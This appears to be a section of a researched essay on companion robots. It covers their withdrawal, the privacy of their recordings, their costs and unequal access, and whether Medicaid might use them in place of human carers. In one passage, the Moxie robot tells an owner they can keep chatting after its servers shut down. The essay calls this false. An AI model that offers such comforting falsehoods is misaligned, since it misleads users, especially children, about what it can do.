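A robot can also change while it remains in the home. ElliQ and Hyodol, the South Korean doll, both moved from scripted talk to language models, and users who liked the old manner might miss it. Nobody seems to have studied how users reacted. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes an 87-year-old who believed that an imaginary animal was persecuting her. When her robot stopped speaking, she sometimes blamed the animal. A server failure could frighten someone like her as well as sadden her.

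Moving into care can also separate people from their robots. Hung and colleagues found that some Canadian care homes let relatives steer video-call robots through the corridors, while others worried that the cameras would show other residents. A home with similar worries might refuse a new resident's robot if it has a camera, when she is also losing her flat and her neighbours.

When the user dies, relatives may miss the robot too, and they may have to decide what to do with it.

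### Moxie

The best-documented closure is that of Embodied, an American company that released Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10, in 2020. The 15-inch robot had an animated face and could play games, tell jokes and talk with children about their interests and feelings. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), all these abilities required a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, so Moxie could work only as long as Embodied paid to run that system.

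In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing because a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute, and that Moxie would probably stop working within days. According to its *Closing FAQs*, repairs, warranties and the parents' app would all end, and no staff would remain to answer questions. Embodied offered no refunds, but said that if somebody bought the company or its assets, it would do its best to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday present. Parents who had borrowed money to buy the robot had to contact their lender, so some may have gone on paying for it after it stopped working.

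The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice, and the company described its few days' warning as a courtesy. Amazon, a richer company, could afford to do more for its customers when it dropped a $2,349.99 version of its Astro robot the same year. It refunded buyers and gave them a $300 credit, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*.

Parents also had to explain the closure to their children, and Embodied supplied a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab" to help them do so in terms a child could follow. Videos of crying children soon spread on social media. They show that some children were very upset, but not how many, or how the children felt a month later. Families whose children took the news calmly had little reason to post a video.

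One owner, Heather, filmed herself asking Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf once the company had turned it off. Moxie said it liked the idea, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". This was false, because Moxie could not chat without its servers. It told her that it loved her too and asked whether she wanted to share a special memory before they said goodbye. An adult can see that the software is improvising, but a six-year-old who got the same answer might reasonably expect the robot to go on talking, and would then need a second explanation from her parents.

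Embodied said in its notice that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. Less than two weeks after the first news reports, its chief executive announced a plan to do roughly that. AppleInsider's *moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* describes how a program called OpenMoxie would run on a computer in the family's home, and the robot would connect to that computer for its basic functions. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that accompanied the finished program, gave 30 January as the latest date the servers would stop. That gave Moxie up to seven weeks more than the first notice had led families to expect.

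To keep Moxie working, owners had to install a final update while the servers were still running, then set up the program themselves with help from a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Embodied offered no support or warranty and did not promise that the result complied with consumer protection rules. Parents who were comfortable with computers could keep their child's robot going. A family that had put Moxie away in November and missed the emails probably could not. Many 85-year-olds living alone probably couldn't either, if their own robot's maker offered a similar fix.

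Owners of Jibo, a tabletop robot from a company founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, had gone through something similar in 2019. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that the robots said goodbye to their owners 18 months after the launch, though nobody had yet set a date for switching off the servers. One owner's eight-year-old granddaughter, whom a count of customers would have left out, wrote Jibo a letter saying that she would have saved the company if she had had enough money.

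### A robot that kept working

Children can keep a robot after its maker stops supporting it. After four years, 18 of 19 Canadian families still had Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, explain that the families had bought the robot themselves and that its basic functions did not depend on outside servers. When the software updates stopped, one family felt that the robot had been "cut off", but it still worked.

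The children could therefore outgrow Luka at their own pace. Some passed it on to younger siblings, and one girl now pretended to be its teacher. Many still cared about it. When a nine-year-old boy's Luka ran out of battery, he cried and said the family had killed it. He calmed down once it restarted. The only family that no longer had its Luka had given it to a younger cousin when they moved to a smaller flat. Their daughter had lost interest in it and didn't much mind.

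Since nobody took Luka away from these families, the study shows lasting affection but offers little evidence about withdrawal. The families had also been keen enough to buy a reading robot and join a study about it. Some details are unreliable, because Zhao and McEwen report that one family gave Luka away, but also that it hung a name plaque above the robot and kept it as a reminder of their daughter's progress. Luka is still a useful comparison with Moxie, because both makers stopped supporting their robots but only Moxie's owners faced losing theirs.

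### Thirteen people in Osaka

Only one study seems to have focused on what happens after a robot leaves an older person's home. In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) lent the small humanoid RoBoHoN to 13 people for between 32 and 134 days. Their average age was 83, and most had some cognitive decline. Twelve lived in their own homes and one in a nursing home. The researchers questioned them on the day the robot was collected and again two months later, and also interviewed relatives or care staff.

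Twelve of the 13 said they had felt lonely without the robot. The researchers call this distress, a rather strong word given that nine people got over it within a week, some within a day or two. They were busy with housework or a day centre or, in one case, worried about an eye problem. Another three needed a month or more. All 13 were glad to have had the robot.

One of the three, an 86-year-old woman, still thought of RoBoHoN about seven times a day, and a neighbour lent her a talking animal-shaped thermometer as a substitute. Her daughter said she had come to rely on the robot too.

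The hardest case was an 83-year-old woman in the nursing home, who had no relatives. She had screamed every day before the robot came. She did so more often after it left, especially at night, and the staff realised only then how much it had calmed her. She was still lonely two months later. Her caregiver nevertheless opposed bringing the robot back temporarily, since a second loss might make things worse. One drawback of the robot was that the woman had become more aggressive towards certain residents while she had it.

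In interviews, most people said they had recovered within a week, but the average questionnaire answer to "I feel lonely" rose from 1.8 on the day the robot left to 2.8 two months later, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers suggest that some loneliness lingered. But people could also have stopped missing the robot and become as lonely again as they were before it came. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived. It also had no control group, and people with memory problems may not accurately remember how long a feeling lasted.

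*Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a care-home trial with a better design. The trial measured residents for eight weeks without a robot, gave them one called Kabochan for eight weeks, withdrew it for eight and then brought it back. Comparing the two periods without the robot would show whether residents were worse off after losing it than before they had it.

The Osaka figures are weak evidence that longer use makes the loss harder. All three people who took a month or more to recover had lived with the robot for at least 120 days, as had two others who recovered within a week. The eight people who had it for less time all recovered within a week. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the 120-day cutoff was chosen after the fact to fit the data. Several of those who recovered quickly had the robot for about 110 days, and ten more days are very unlikely to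 have made the difference.

The study may also understate the problem. Three other participants bought a RoBoHoN of their own when the researchers came to collect the borrowed one, so the results leave them out. They may well have been among those who would have missed it most, and they had the money to replace it.

### Losing the robot or losing the people

Hung and colleagues describe a Canadian study of robots that relatives could steer remotely during video calls. The study included 18 care-home residents with dementia. One resident was sad when the robot went: "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." Another, a man with a phone beside his bed, expected no change. Interviews like these show that people react differently, but not how common each reaction is.

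The sad resident may have been describing two losses, since she called the robot a friend but also missed the people on its screen. If her family could no longer visit by video, a replacement robot without video calls would not help her much, while an ordinary tablet might. Users of BOCCO emo, the Tokyo robot whose replies came from staff, would likewise lose contact with the staff as well as the robot.

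### Harm from losing something good

Losing a companion robot could harm Rosa, the 83-year-old from earlier examples, even if the robot had done her nothing but good. While she had it, she might have been less lonely, seen her friends as often as before, and still had a phone call from her son every evening.

Some of the harm would be the loss of the benefit, but she could also end up worse off than before the robot came. Suppose her score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is normally 45 and falls to 42 with the robot, about the improvement in the Tokyo trial. When the city withdraws the robot, her score jumps to 51 for two months and then returns to 45. Each month with the robot was 3 points better than normal, and each of the two months after it was 6 points worse, or 12 in all. She would come out ahead only if she had the robot for more than four months, so after a four-week trial she would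 have been better off without it.

These numbers are invented, and adding up points across months is crude, but they illustrate why a study can't measure the whole effect if it takes its last measurement while the robot is still in the home. Participants in short trials, which provide most of the evidence on loneliness, may even fare worst if the pain of losing a robot isn't smaller after a shorter stay. The Osaka data hint that it is smaller, which would be reassuring for researchers who run short trials but worrying for programmes that run for a year or two and then close.

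Any habits Rosa had lost, such as checking her pillbox, would add to the harm. Popular Science mentions a more extreme case, in which an experimental brain implant reduced a woman's epileptic seizures from three a month to none, until the company behind it ran out of money and surgeons removed it. The implant clearly helped her, but anyone deciding whether to offer one to another patient would want to take its removal into account.

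All company ends. People buy dogs knowing they will probably outlive them, and hardly anyone thinks this is a good reason not to have a dog. The Osaka participants seem to have felt much the same about their robots. One of them, an 89-year-old, said that separation is inevitable and that she wanted a series of encounters. So the prospect of loss is a poor reason to refuse someone a robot they would enjoy for years.

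Losing a robot differs from losing a dog in one respect, however. A company or public agency decides when to switch off a working robot, and could often choose a later date or a gentler way of doing it. The owner bears most of the harm from that decision and usually has no say in it.

Some benefits can outlast the robot. One Osaka participant, who had been shy, said she was still more open with people two months later. The woman in the nursing home still opened and closed her curtains on time, as the robot had taught her to. Losing a robot does less harm if it has helped its owner build a habit she can keep up alone.

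### What becomes of the conversations

A robot that has listened to someone for years may leave recordings or transcripts behind. Embodied promised to delete all personal data securely when it dissolved, but its notice also said that if somebody bought the company, the data would pass to the new owner and fall under that owner's privacy policy. Embodied was looking for someone to take over Moxie at the time, so the rescue many parents hoped for could also have given the new owner whatever the robot had collected about their children.

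Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* notes that the manufacturer's privacy policy asked parents to teach their children never to give out personal information without permission. That is a lot to expect of a five-year-old, because the robot encourages children to talk about their feelings.

Adults misjudge this too. One of the Osaka participants said she could tell RoBoHoN anything because it wouldn't repeat what she said. But the robot sent her speech to a remote server to turn it into text, and the researchers were using the robot partly to collect conversations for improving it. Participants and their families had given written consent, but she seems to have thought of the robot as a confidant.

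A user's death raises the question of who decides what happens to the information her robot collected. Intuition Robotics presumably keeps ElliQ users' information for years after they die, as it does when people stop using the service. Rosa's son might treasure a recording of his mother's voice, but he might also learn things about her marriage that she had told the robot and chosen not to tell him. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is working with older people on what should happen to such robots, and to the private information they hold, after their owners die. "We don't know the answers," she says. For now, a user who cares about this would do well to ask the maker what it will do and to tell her family what she wants.

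## Who can get a companion robot, and who goes without?

Some older people can afford a companion robot and some are given one, but most have neither option. New York State and South Korean local governments give away talking robots, but these have probably reached fewer than one in a hundred of the people they might suit. Money is only part of the problem, because a talking robot's owner also needs an internet connection and must be able to hear the robot and speak its language. How unjust this unequal access is depends on how much the robots help people.

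### What the robots cost

The prices for ElliQ and for NEO, a humanoid home robot, come from their makers, NEO's from Jang, Sleeper and Børnich's *NEO Home Robot* (2025). Shops charge different prices for Joy for All pets, so the range below comes from The Senior List's *Joy for All Dog Review*, which gives typical prices for December 2025. The price of LOVOT, a cuddly Japanese robot on wheels, comes from its help page for overseas buyers, *Where and how much do I need to pay*. PARO's is the launch price in Gizmodo's *Paro the $5000 Therapeutic Seal Now Available in America*, which is many years old and only a rough guide.

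| Robot | To buy | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Joy for All pet | $65 to $180 | Batteries only |
| PARO | $5,000 at its US launch | No fee known |
| ElliQ | Lease only, $249 to start | $59, or $49 or $39 with one or two years paid upfront |
| LOVOT | 1,072,500 yen with lifetime service | Nothing more on this plan |
| NEO | $20,000 | $499 to rent instead |

The cheap pets cost more to keep than the table suggests. The same cat sells for $124.99 in Walmart's *Joy For All Companion Pet Cat (Black and White Tuxedo)* and for $174.99 from an outside seller in Target's *Joy For All Companion Pet Cat in Black and White Tuxedo*. According to The Senior List, a set of four batteries lasts between two weeks and a month. At $1.50 a battery, replacements would cost roughly $70 to $160 a year. One Target customer, who buys the cats for his mother with dementia, wrote that they tend to break after about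 six months. He thought two a year was a small price for the comfort they gave her, but two cost $350 at Target's price.

LOVOT costs more outside Japan. A buyer in Singapore would pay a support fee of 120,000 yen, a handling fee of 6,000 yen and about 70,000 yen for shipping, which adds 18% before tax. BEX's *International Ownership Package* (2026) bundles the robot with lifetime service and accessories for $8,888. Owners in Japan can pay for the service monthly, but according to LOVOT's *Frequently asked questions*, the robot stops moving and its memories are deleted if they cancel. A cheaper pause plan keeps the memories for a set period. The maker will buy back a LOVOT 2.0, an earlier model, for 10,000 yen, so a family that runs out of money recovers little.

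The humanoid robot NEO mainly does housework, though it also holds conversations using a language model. The minimum rental is six months (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so the cheapest way to try it costs about $3,000. It is too new for anyone to know whether it relieves loneliness.

Few individuals buy a PARO. Fortune (2022) reports that licensed American nursing homes can get the robot seal free, and that 28 in Washington State had started using it the year before. JAXA's *PARO*, a page from Japan's space agency, says that Medicare and private insurers reimburse prescribed therapy with the seal for patients diagnosed with conditions such as anxiety, pain or depression. This may cover sessions with a therapist, but not necessarily a seal to keep at home. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *PARO*, a commentary otherwise friendly to the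 robot, criticises the maker's business model because so few people benefit.

### ElliQ on a very low income

Suppose Rosa, the 83-year-old from earlier examples, lives in the United States and has no income except Supplemental Security Income (SSI). This is a federal benefit for people who are over 65 or disabled and have very little money. The full rate for one person in 2026 is $994 a month, or $11,928 a year. In round numbers, ElliQ would cost her

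250 + 12 × 60 = $970

in the first year, or $957 at the exact list price. That is about 8% of her income, nearly a whole month's benefit. Later years would cost about 6%. If she also had to start paying $40 a month for internet access, the first year would cost $1,450, or 12% of her income. Renting NEO for a year would take half of it.

Rosa would also pay more than a richer customer for the same robot. Including the starting fee, two years cost $1,185 if paid in advance and $1,665 if paid monthly. But SSI generally limits a single person to $2,000 in savings and similar assets, so paying in advance would take more than half of the most she could have saved. The monthly plan also lacks the 30-day trial that comes with the longer plans. If she cancelled and nobody sent the robot back within 45 days, Intuition Robotics would charge her $1,500, a month and a half of her income.

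When Intuition Robotics put ElliQ on sale in 2022, the annual plan cost $29.99 a month. It now costs $49, an increase of 63%, while the SSI benefit rate has risen by about 18%.

Most older Americans have more money than this. For someone on the average Social Security retirement benefit, roughly $2,000 a month, ElliQ would cost about 4% of their income in the first year. Many people spend that much on television and a phone, so cost alone doesn't explain why so few have one.

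### Barriers other than price

Many people couldn't use even a free ElliQ, because it needs Wi-Fi. Fry (2023), in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, points out that users must also know their Wi-Fi password. Older people on low incomes, who most need a free robot, are less likely to have broadband at home.

ElliQ speaks only English. A widow in Queens who speaks only Cantonese may have fewer people to talk to than her English-speaking neighbours, and she can't talk to the robot. Accents and dialects can cause problems even in a supported language. Dorothy Elicati, the bereaved New Yorker who wondered how she would have coped without ElliQ, has traces of a Bronx accent and sometimes has to repeat herself. Fry doesn't attribute this to her accent, but someone with a strong regional dialect, or whose speech is slurred after a stroke, would probably have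 more trouble.

Hearing loss also makes it harder for people to understand what the robot says. ElliQ has a screen with large buttons, but pressing buttons is a poor substitute for conversation. The company trains its support staff to help people with poor hearing, shaky hands or blurred vision. However, its main support line is by telephone, which can also be hard for people with hearing loss, and is open on weekdays from nine to five Eastern time.

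Intuition Robotics does not recommend ElliQ for people with severe cognitive impairment, and public agencies interpret this differently. Dutchess County screens out anyone with Alzheimer's or another dementia, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*. Maryland's Commission on Aging, however, gave an ElliQ to Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow with early-onset Alzheimer's. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes how the robot reminds her to take her ten medications, plays audiobooks and tracks her pain. She can evidently use it now, but Dutchess County's caution also makes sense, because her illness will probably get worse and she may later be unable to say whether she still wants the robot.

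The home has to suit the robot too. ElliQ needs only a table and a socket in the room where its owner spends the day. LOVOT moves around on wheels, so steps and clutter would get in its way. NEO is five feet six inches tall and weighs 66 pounds, which is large for a studio flat. People who live with others also need them to accept a device with cameras and microphones.

Finally, somebody often has to find the robot and arrange its delivery. Intuition Robotics says ElliQ takes less than five minutes to set up, followed by a ten-minute introduction from the robot, and the company will guide new users through setup by phone. Signing up may be harder. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a senior housing complex in Elmira, New York, has an ElliQ because a volunteer who visits her enrolled her. People without visitors have to learn about the program some other way.

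A robotic cat avoids nearly all of these problems. It needs no internet connection, works for speakers of any language, and suits many people with dementia. But it can't hold a conversation. A Polish-speaking man in New York with dementia and little money could probably get a robotic cat, but not a robot that talks with him.

### Who the trials leave out

Researchers have also left out many of the people with the most need. The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo admitted only people without cognitive or physical impairments. Nearly everyone screened qualified, but housebound or confused people were unlikely to respond to a recruitment flyer. The trial also included too few men to show much about lonely men.

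Greg Olsen, who runs New York's Office for the Aging, told Fry that the office's average client is an 83-year-old woman with a low income and four to ten chronic conditions. She is about the same age as the average participant in the Tokyo trial, but with that many conditions she might well have a physical impairment that would have excluded her from it.

The Pittsburgh trial of robotic pets included people with dementia but enrolled each person together with a caregiver, so it can't show how a robotic pet would affect someone with dementia without a caregiver. Satake and colleagues' review left out people with cognitive impairment.

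Researchers have good reasons for some of these rules. People with dementia may be unable to consent, and their answers to a loneliness questionnaire may be unreliable. But the rules leave agencies guessing how a robot will affect their frailer clients. A housebound woman might benefit more than the Tokyo participants because her days are emptier, or less because she is in pain and tired of being interrupted.

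### New York's free robots

New York announced in May 2022 that it would give away more than 800 ElliQ robots. Older people apply through their county's office for the aging, where case managers assess them with questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?" Any caregivers also say whether they think the robot would suit the person. The state asks for a stable Wi-Fi connection and offers the robot only in English.

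By September 2023 a little over 300 people had received a robot. In March 2026 Hoodline, citing the Associated Press, put the number at about 750 out of about 900 units, although the same article also mentions about 900 already placed. New York has about 4.6 million people aged 60 or over. If 11.8% of them are lonely, the rate WHO gives for older people, that is about 540,000 people, and 750 robots would have reached about one in 720 of them. Many of the others would not want a robot or could not use one. Even if only one lonely person in ten were suitable, the scheme would have reached between 1% and 2% of that smaller group.

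If the lower figure is right, some robots still had no user almost four years after the announcement, while people were on waiting lists. The state may therefore have too few staff to assess people and match them with robots, or the robots may be in the wrong counties, and buying more robots would not fix either problem.

WAMC puts the cost of the state's two-year rollout at $1.4 million, or about $1,700 for each of the 834 robots it planned to place. The state paid this cost, not the users. At the time, anyone could lease an ElliQ for two years for about $970. The difference may have paid for training and support, but WAMC does not break the figure down.

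Nobody seems to have published a plan for what happens if the programme's funding stops. Each ElliQ user would have to pay $59 a month, find someone else to pay, or return the robot. When a user dies or returns a robot, the company resets it and sends it to another person. This lets one robot serve several people, but it also means that users don't own a robot they could keep when the programme ends.

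New York's older scheme is much larger and simpler. The state has given out more than 31,000 robotic pets since 2018, up from 21,000 in 2022, and more than 20 other states have copied it, according to Herndon's *Paws-itive Companions*. Using the same estimate of lonely older people, that is about one pet for every 18. If the programme closed, the pets already in people's homes would keep working until they broke.

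At the $140 that a Joy for All pet cost in 2022, the $1.4 million spent on ElliQ would have bought 10,000 pets. No trial has compared the two, so it is hard to say whether that would have been better. Pets might help each person less but do more good in total because they would reach more people. In a press release, the pets' maker, Ageless Innovation (2026), reports more than 750,000 "adoptions" so far, of which New York has supplied about 4%. Families, care homes and other agencies presumably paid for most of the rest.

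### Other American schemes

Agencies in Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Washington State and Maryland have also given people ElliQs, and Washington has added the robot to its Medicaid programme. AARP describes these schemes as pilots and gives no numbers, so the share of eligible people they reach is unclear. Local agencies seem to largely decide who gets a robot. Dor Skuler, ElliQ's co-founder, told WAMC that he has little formal say in this in New York, and that he would rather place fewer robots than give them to people they might harm.

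Where someone lives can therefore matter as much as their income. An eligible woman in a New York county may get a robotic cat free, while customers in Minnesota pay for the same pets themselves, according to Minnesota Aging and Disability Resources' *Interactive Companion Pet*, an entry in the state's service directory.

### Hyodol in South Korea, PARO in Okayama

South Korean local governments buy Hyodol dolls with public money and choose who receives them, mostly older people who live alone and have little money. The doll's maker says about 14,500 are in use, roughly 19 times the number of ElliQs placed in New York. But a little over two million South Koreans aged 65 or over live alone, so even if every doll were in one of their homes, only about 0.7% of them would have one.

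The doll suits this kind of scheme because its movement alerts let a welfare office monitor people it can't visit every day. That gives the office a reason to choose people at risk of dying alone, who may or may not be lonely. Walter, the contented man outside his village, would be a sensible choice for the movement alerts but would gain little from the doll's company.

If a local government stopped paying, the user would probably keep a soft doll but lose the conversation, which depends on ChatGPT, and the monitoring, which needs someone to receive the alerts. No published account seems to explain who would take over. For someone whose family relies on the alerts, losing them could matter more than losing the conversation.

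The city of Okayama, in western Japan, lends out companion robots. *メンタルコミットロボットパロ*, a report by the leasing company Daiwa Lease, records that 144 people borrowed a PARO between February 2014 and March 2024. Of these, 82 kept it for six months or less and 28 for more than a year, with at least one keeping it for 103 months. In the last year of the figures, about a dozen people had one at any given time.

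Lending lets people find out whether they like a robot before anyone spends thousands of dollars on one for them, and a returned seal can go to someone else. Surprisingly few people borrowed one in ten years. The city may have had few seals to lend, or few people may have wanted one, and we can't tell which from the number of users alone.

### Do richer people own more robots?

There seem to be no published data on who owns companion robots by income or education. LOVOT's maker surveyed buyers between May 2023 and January 2024, but the results it published are about how they came to buy one (36.1% had encountered a LOVOT in a shop beforehand). Olsen's description of his average client covers everyone his agency serves, not only those with robots. Without data on individual incomes, nobody can calculate a concentration index, which would show whether ownership is concentrated among richer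 or poorer people.

The expensive robots probably go mostly to richer people. ElliQ and Hyodol may be spread more evenly, or even go more often to poorer people, because agencies give so many away. People who are neither rich nor served by an agency might be the least likely to get a robot. A retired school secretary with $28,000 a year could afford ElliQ only by giving up something else, and she might not be on any case manager's list. A survey that compared the average incomes of owners and non-owners could miss people like her.

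The gap between rich and poor countries is easier to see, because ElliQ is sold only in the United States and NEO's first deliveries are mainly there too.

### Is unequal access unjust?

Unequal access is arguably unjust because loneliness is a serious harm, and people with little money have fewer ways to relieve it. They may be unable to afford taxis, lunches out or a flight to see a daughter. If a robot would relieve Rosa's loneliness and she goes without only because she is poor or speaks Spanish, her access to something she badly needs depends on things she can't reasonably be expected to change. Most people would object if someone went without a wheelchair for those reasons.

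The comparison with wheelchairs only works if the robots do people a lot of good. Hardly anyone minds that rich people can afford more sunbed sessions. The Tokyo trial, the best evidence for robots at home, found only a small improvement, and New York's 95% figure doesn't show how much ElliQ helps. On this evidence, going without a robot is probably a small loss for most people, much smaller than going without a wheelchair.

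A few people might even be better off without a robot. Lipham likes the bingo nights in her complex, but she told WAMC that she had recently skipped one to stay home and chat with ElliQ, which she prefers to the other players. She also feels less inclined to go outside. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness in older adults at Northwell Health on Long Island, told WAMC that giving an artificial companion to an extremely lonely person could harm their social life, because very lonely people already tend to want less conversation with others. If she is right, New York may be selecting some of the people most at risk of this harm when it asks about loneliness.

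Others have used the robot to meet people. Divelbiss says she has made new acquaintances since getting hers, and Rosemary Uzzo of Westchester found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners and hopes to organise gatherings. But Uzzo already had an active social life. Three people are weak evidence, but their experiences suggest that a robot might help sociable people see more of others while giving withdrawn people a reason to stay in. This possibility is worth testing. If it is true, handing out more robots could widen the gap in human company even as it makes access to robots more equal.

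A more modest complaint, which doesn't depend on the trials, is that a state spending public money on something people enjoy ought to share it fairly. Most ElliQ users who answer surveys say they like it. A public library that stocked only English books would be unfair to Spanish-speaking taxpayers even if reading did nothing for their health. New York could address the complaint without waiting for a Spanish-speaking ElliQ by offering people who can't use the robot a pet or a regular visitor.

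Suppose the state offered Rosa either an ElliQ for a year or the $970 it would cost her, and she took the cash to fix her teeth and visit her sister. It would be odd to call her lack of a robot the injustice, since her problem was having too little money. The state has more reason to fund broadband and hearing aids than the robot, because they would help her talk to her son as well as to a machine.

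## Could robots replace human care for people who cannot pay for it?

Companion robots could take over some of what home carers do, such as giving reminders, keeping people company and checking each day that they are all right, but they can't do the physical work. No study seems to have shown a public programme cutting someone's care because they had a companion robot. But programmes have a strong financial incentive to do so, and Washington State now pays for the ElliQ robot as a form of help with daily living.

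### How two-tier care could come about

Poorer people could end up with machines in place of carers without anybody intending it.

Human care tends to get more expensive. A factory can make more cars per worker each decade, but an hour of sitting with Rosa, the 83-year-old from earlier examples, always takes an hour. Carers' wages still have to rise roughly in step with other wages, or carers will leave for better-paid work. The price of the hour therefore goes up even though Rosa gets nothing extra for it. Economists call this the cost disease. In Washington State, Medicaid's payment for an hour of agency home care rose 4% between January and July 2025, from $41.16 to $42.92, according to the Department of Social and Health Services' *All HCS Rates* (2025).

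Electronics tend to get cheaper, while public budgets rarely keep up with both the price of care and the number of old people. If a state holds its home care budget flat while the price of an hour rises by 4% a year, after five years it can buy 18% fewer hours, even without a vote to cut the budget.

When a public care budget no longer covers some tasks, officials may decide to use robots, which can give reminders, chat and raise an alarm for a fraction of the price of a carer. They need only think a robot is good enough for those tasks, not that it is as good as a carer. People who pay for their own care can keep their carers and buy a robot too, while people who rely on the state get whatever it provides. This gap may last, because better-off voters who don't use the public service have less reason to defend it.

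Parts of this account are doubtful. ElliQ, for example, has become much more expensive since 2022. The maker of a talking robot has to pay for servers and support staff as well as electronics, and the staff's wages rise like everyone else's. The account also holds only if a government can replace hours of care with a robot, which depends on what the robot can do and what the law allows.

### What the price of a robot buys in human time

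A year of ElliQ on the monthly plan costs about $720, leaving out the starting fee. In 2024 the median American price for non-medical home care was about $33 an hour, according to a survey by the care company CareScout. At that price, $720 buys

720 ÷ 33 ≈ 22 hours a year, or about 25 minutes a week.

Prices have probably risen since, so the money would buy a little less today. Washington's Medicaid programme pays more per hour than this, partly because its rates have to cover the agency's costs as well as the carer's wages. These are its rates for July 2025:

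| Service | Rate | What $720 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Carer from an agency | $42.92 an hour | 17 hours, or 19 minutes a week |
| Carer whom the client chooses | $37.56 an hour | 19 hours, or 22 minutes a week |
| Adult day care | $68.20 to $78.19 a day | 9 or 10 days |
| Home-delivered meals | $8.50 each | 84 meals |

ElliQ users in New York spend about 23 minutes a day with the robot, so the same money buys roughly six times as many minutes with ElliQ as with a carer at the median price. The minutes aren't equivalent, because a carer who comes for 25 minutes can change a light bulb, notice that Rosa's ankle has swollen, and tell her about their own weekend. For someone who is mainly lonely, nine or ten days among other people at a day centre might do more good than a year with a robot, or might be over too soon to matter. No trial seems to have compared the two.

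The savings are more tempting when a robot could replace a visit. Suppose an agency carer comes for 15 minutes every day to make sure Rosa takes her pills. Washington would pay $10.73 a visit, or about $3,900 a year. If ElliQ could do this instead, the state would save about $3,200 a year, or $3.2 million for 1,000 clients like Rosa, but Rosa would have a person with her for 91 fewer hours a year.

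The state would break even with a much smaller cut of 19 minutes a week from each client's care, which an assessor could make by rounding down.

Skuler, who runs ElliQ's maker, argues in Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* that the robot is worthwhile even if it gives someone just one more year of independence. If a year of care at home cost the state $50,000 less than a year in a nursing home, robots costing $720 each would pay for themselves by keeping about one user in 70 at home for an extra year.

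Delaying nursing-home admissions would save money and be good for almost everyone, since most people would rather stay at home. But no trial appears to have tested whether the robot delays them. Cutting care visits saves money whether or not the robot works, so a finance department could like the product even if it doubted Skuler's claim.

### Which tasks a robot could take over

Medicaid's home care programmes divide care into tasks, which makes it easier to see what a robot might replace. Washington State DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), the manual for the state's main home care programme, lists 12 basic activities, including bathing, dressing, eating, using the toilet, getting in and out of bed, and managing medication. It also lists six household and practical tasks, such as cooking, shopping and using the telephone.

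A talking robot can help with medication and telephone calls, and it can remind someone to eat. It can do very little for someone who needs physical help with other tasks. A tabletop robot is therefore unlikely to replace the carer of someone who can't get out of bed alone.

However, personal care also includes talking people through tasks. CMS's *WA-24-0011 §1915(k) Community First Choice State Plan Amendment (SPA)* (2026), the federal government's description of Washington's programme, covers hands-on help, supervision and "cueing", which means prompting someone to do a task themselves. A man with mild dementia may be able to wash and dress but never start unless someone tells him it is time. In theory, a robot could imitate much of his care.

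People with memory problems seem more at risk than people with physical disabilities of having their human care replaced by robots, and they may find it harder to object. A robot's prompt helps them less than it seems to, because a carer who says "time for your shower" also waits, repeats it kindly, turns on the tap and notices a bruise. The companion robot ElliQ can ask whether someone has taken their pills, but a confused person may say yes and be wrong.

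Washington State already applies a sensible limit to simpler machines. It offers a medication reminder as an addition to a personal emergency alarm, but only to people who can take their pills independently once reminded and who have no carer available to help. The second condition stops the state from giving the device to someone whose carer is already doing the job well, but it also means that the device goes only to people without a carer.

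### Washington's Medicaid scheme

In March 2026, Intuition Robotics announced in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* that ElliQ would be available in two of Washington State's programmes. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that Medicaid had never before paid the full cost of a talking robot companion, and that the state had not limited how many suitable clients could have one.

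Community First Choice, the larger of the two programmes, pays for help at home for people who qualify financially for Medicaid and would otherwise need the level of care that a nursing home or similar institution provides. Roads to Community Living helps people move out of a hospital, nursing home or similar institution after a stay of at least 60 days. Its manual, Washington State DSHS's *Roads to Community Living*, already listed ElliQ as a "Smart Care Companion" in July 2025, eight months before the announcement.

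According to ElliQ's application page, clients must also have a case manager and live in their own home or be moving to one, which excludes residents of assisted living and small care homes. The state leases the robot for eligible clients, who pay nothing. However, the programme's ordinary budget for assistive technology doesn't cover the internet service that ElliQ needs.

Roads to Community Living supports people for only 365 days after they leave the institution, and under its manual, case managers are to plan for what clients will need afterwards. A woman who gets ElliQ when she leaves a nursing home might therefore have to give it up a year later, after getting used to it. But Community First Choice now covers the robot too, so she can presumably keep it by moving to that programme if she still qualifies.

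#### A robot that counts as care

New York gives people ElliQ because they are lonely. Washington can't easily do that, because its rules on assistive technology exclude anything solely for recreation. They cover devices that make someone more independent or substitute for human help with a daily or health-related task. The company describes ElliQ in similar terms. On ElliQ's page for case managers, it promises round-the-clock support with daily activities, and in its announcement it describes the robot as a complement to in-person care that also eases the shortage of carers.

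Under the section of the Social Security Act that created Community First Choice, a state can buy items that substitute for human assistance only to the extent that it would otherwise have paid for that assistance. This presumably stops states from spending federal money on extras. It doesn't require assessors to cut anyone's hours, but it makes saving human help the official reason for buying such a device.

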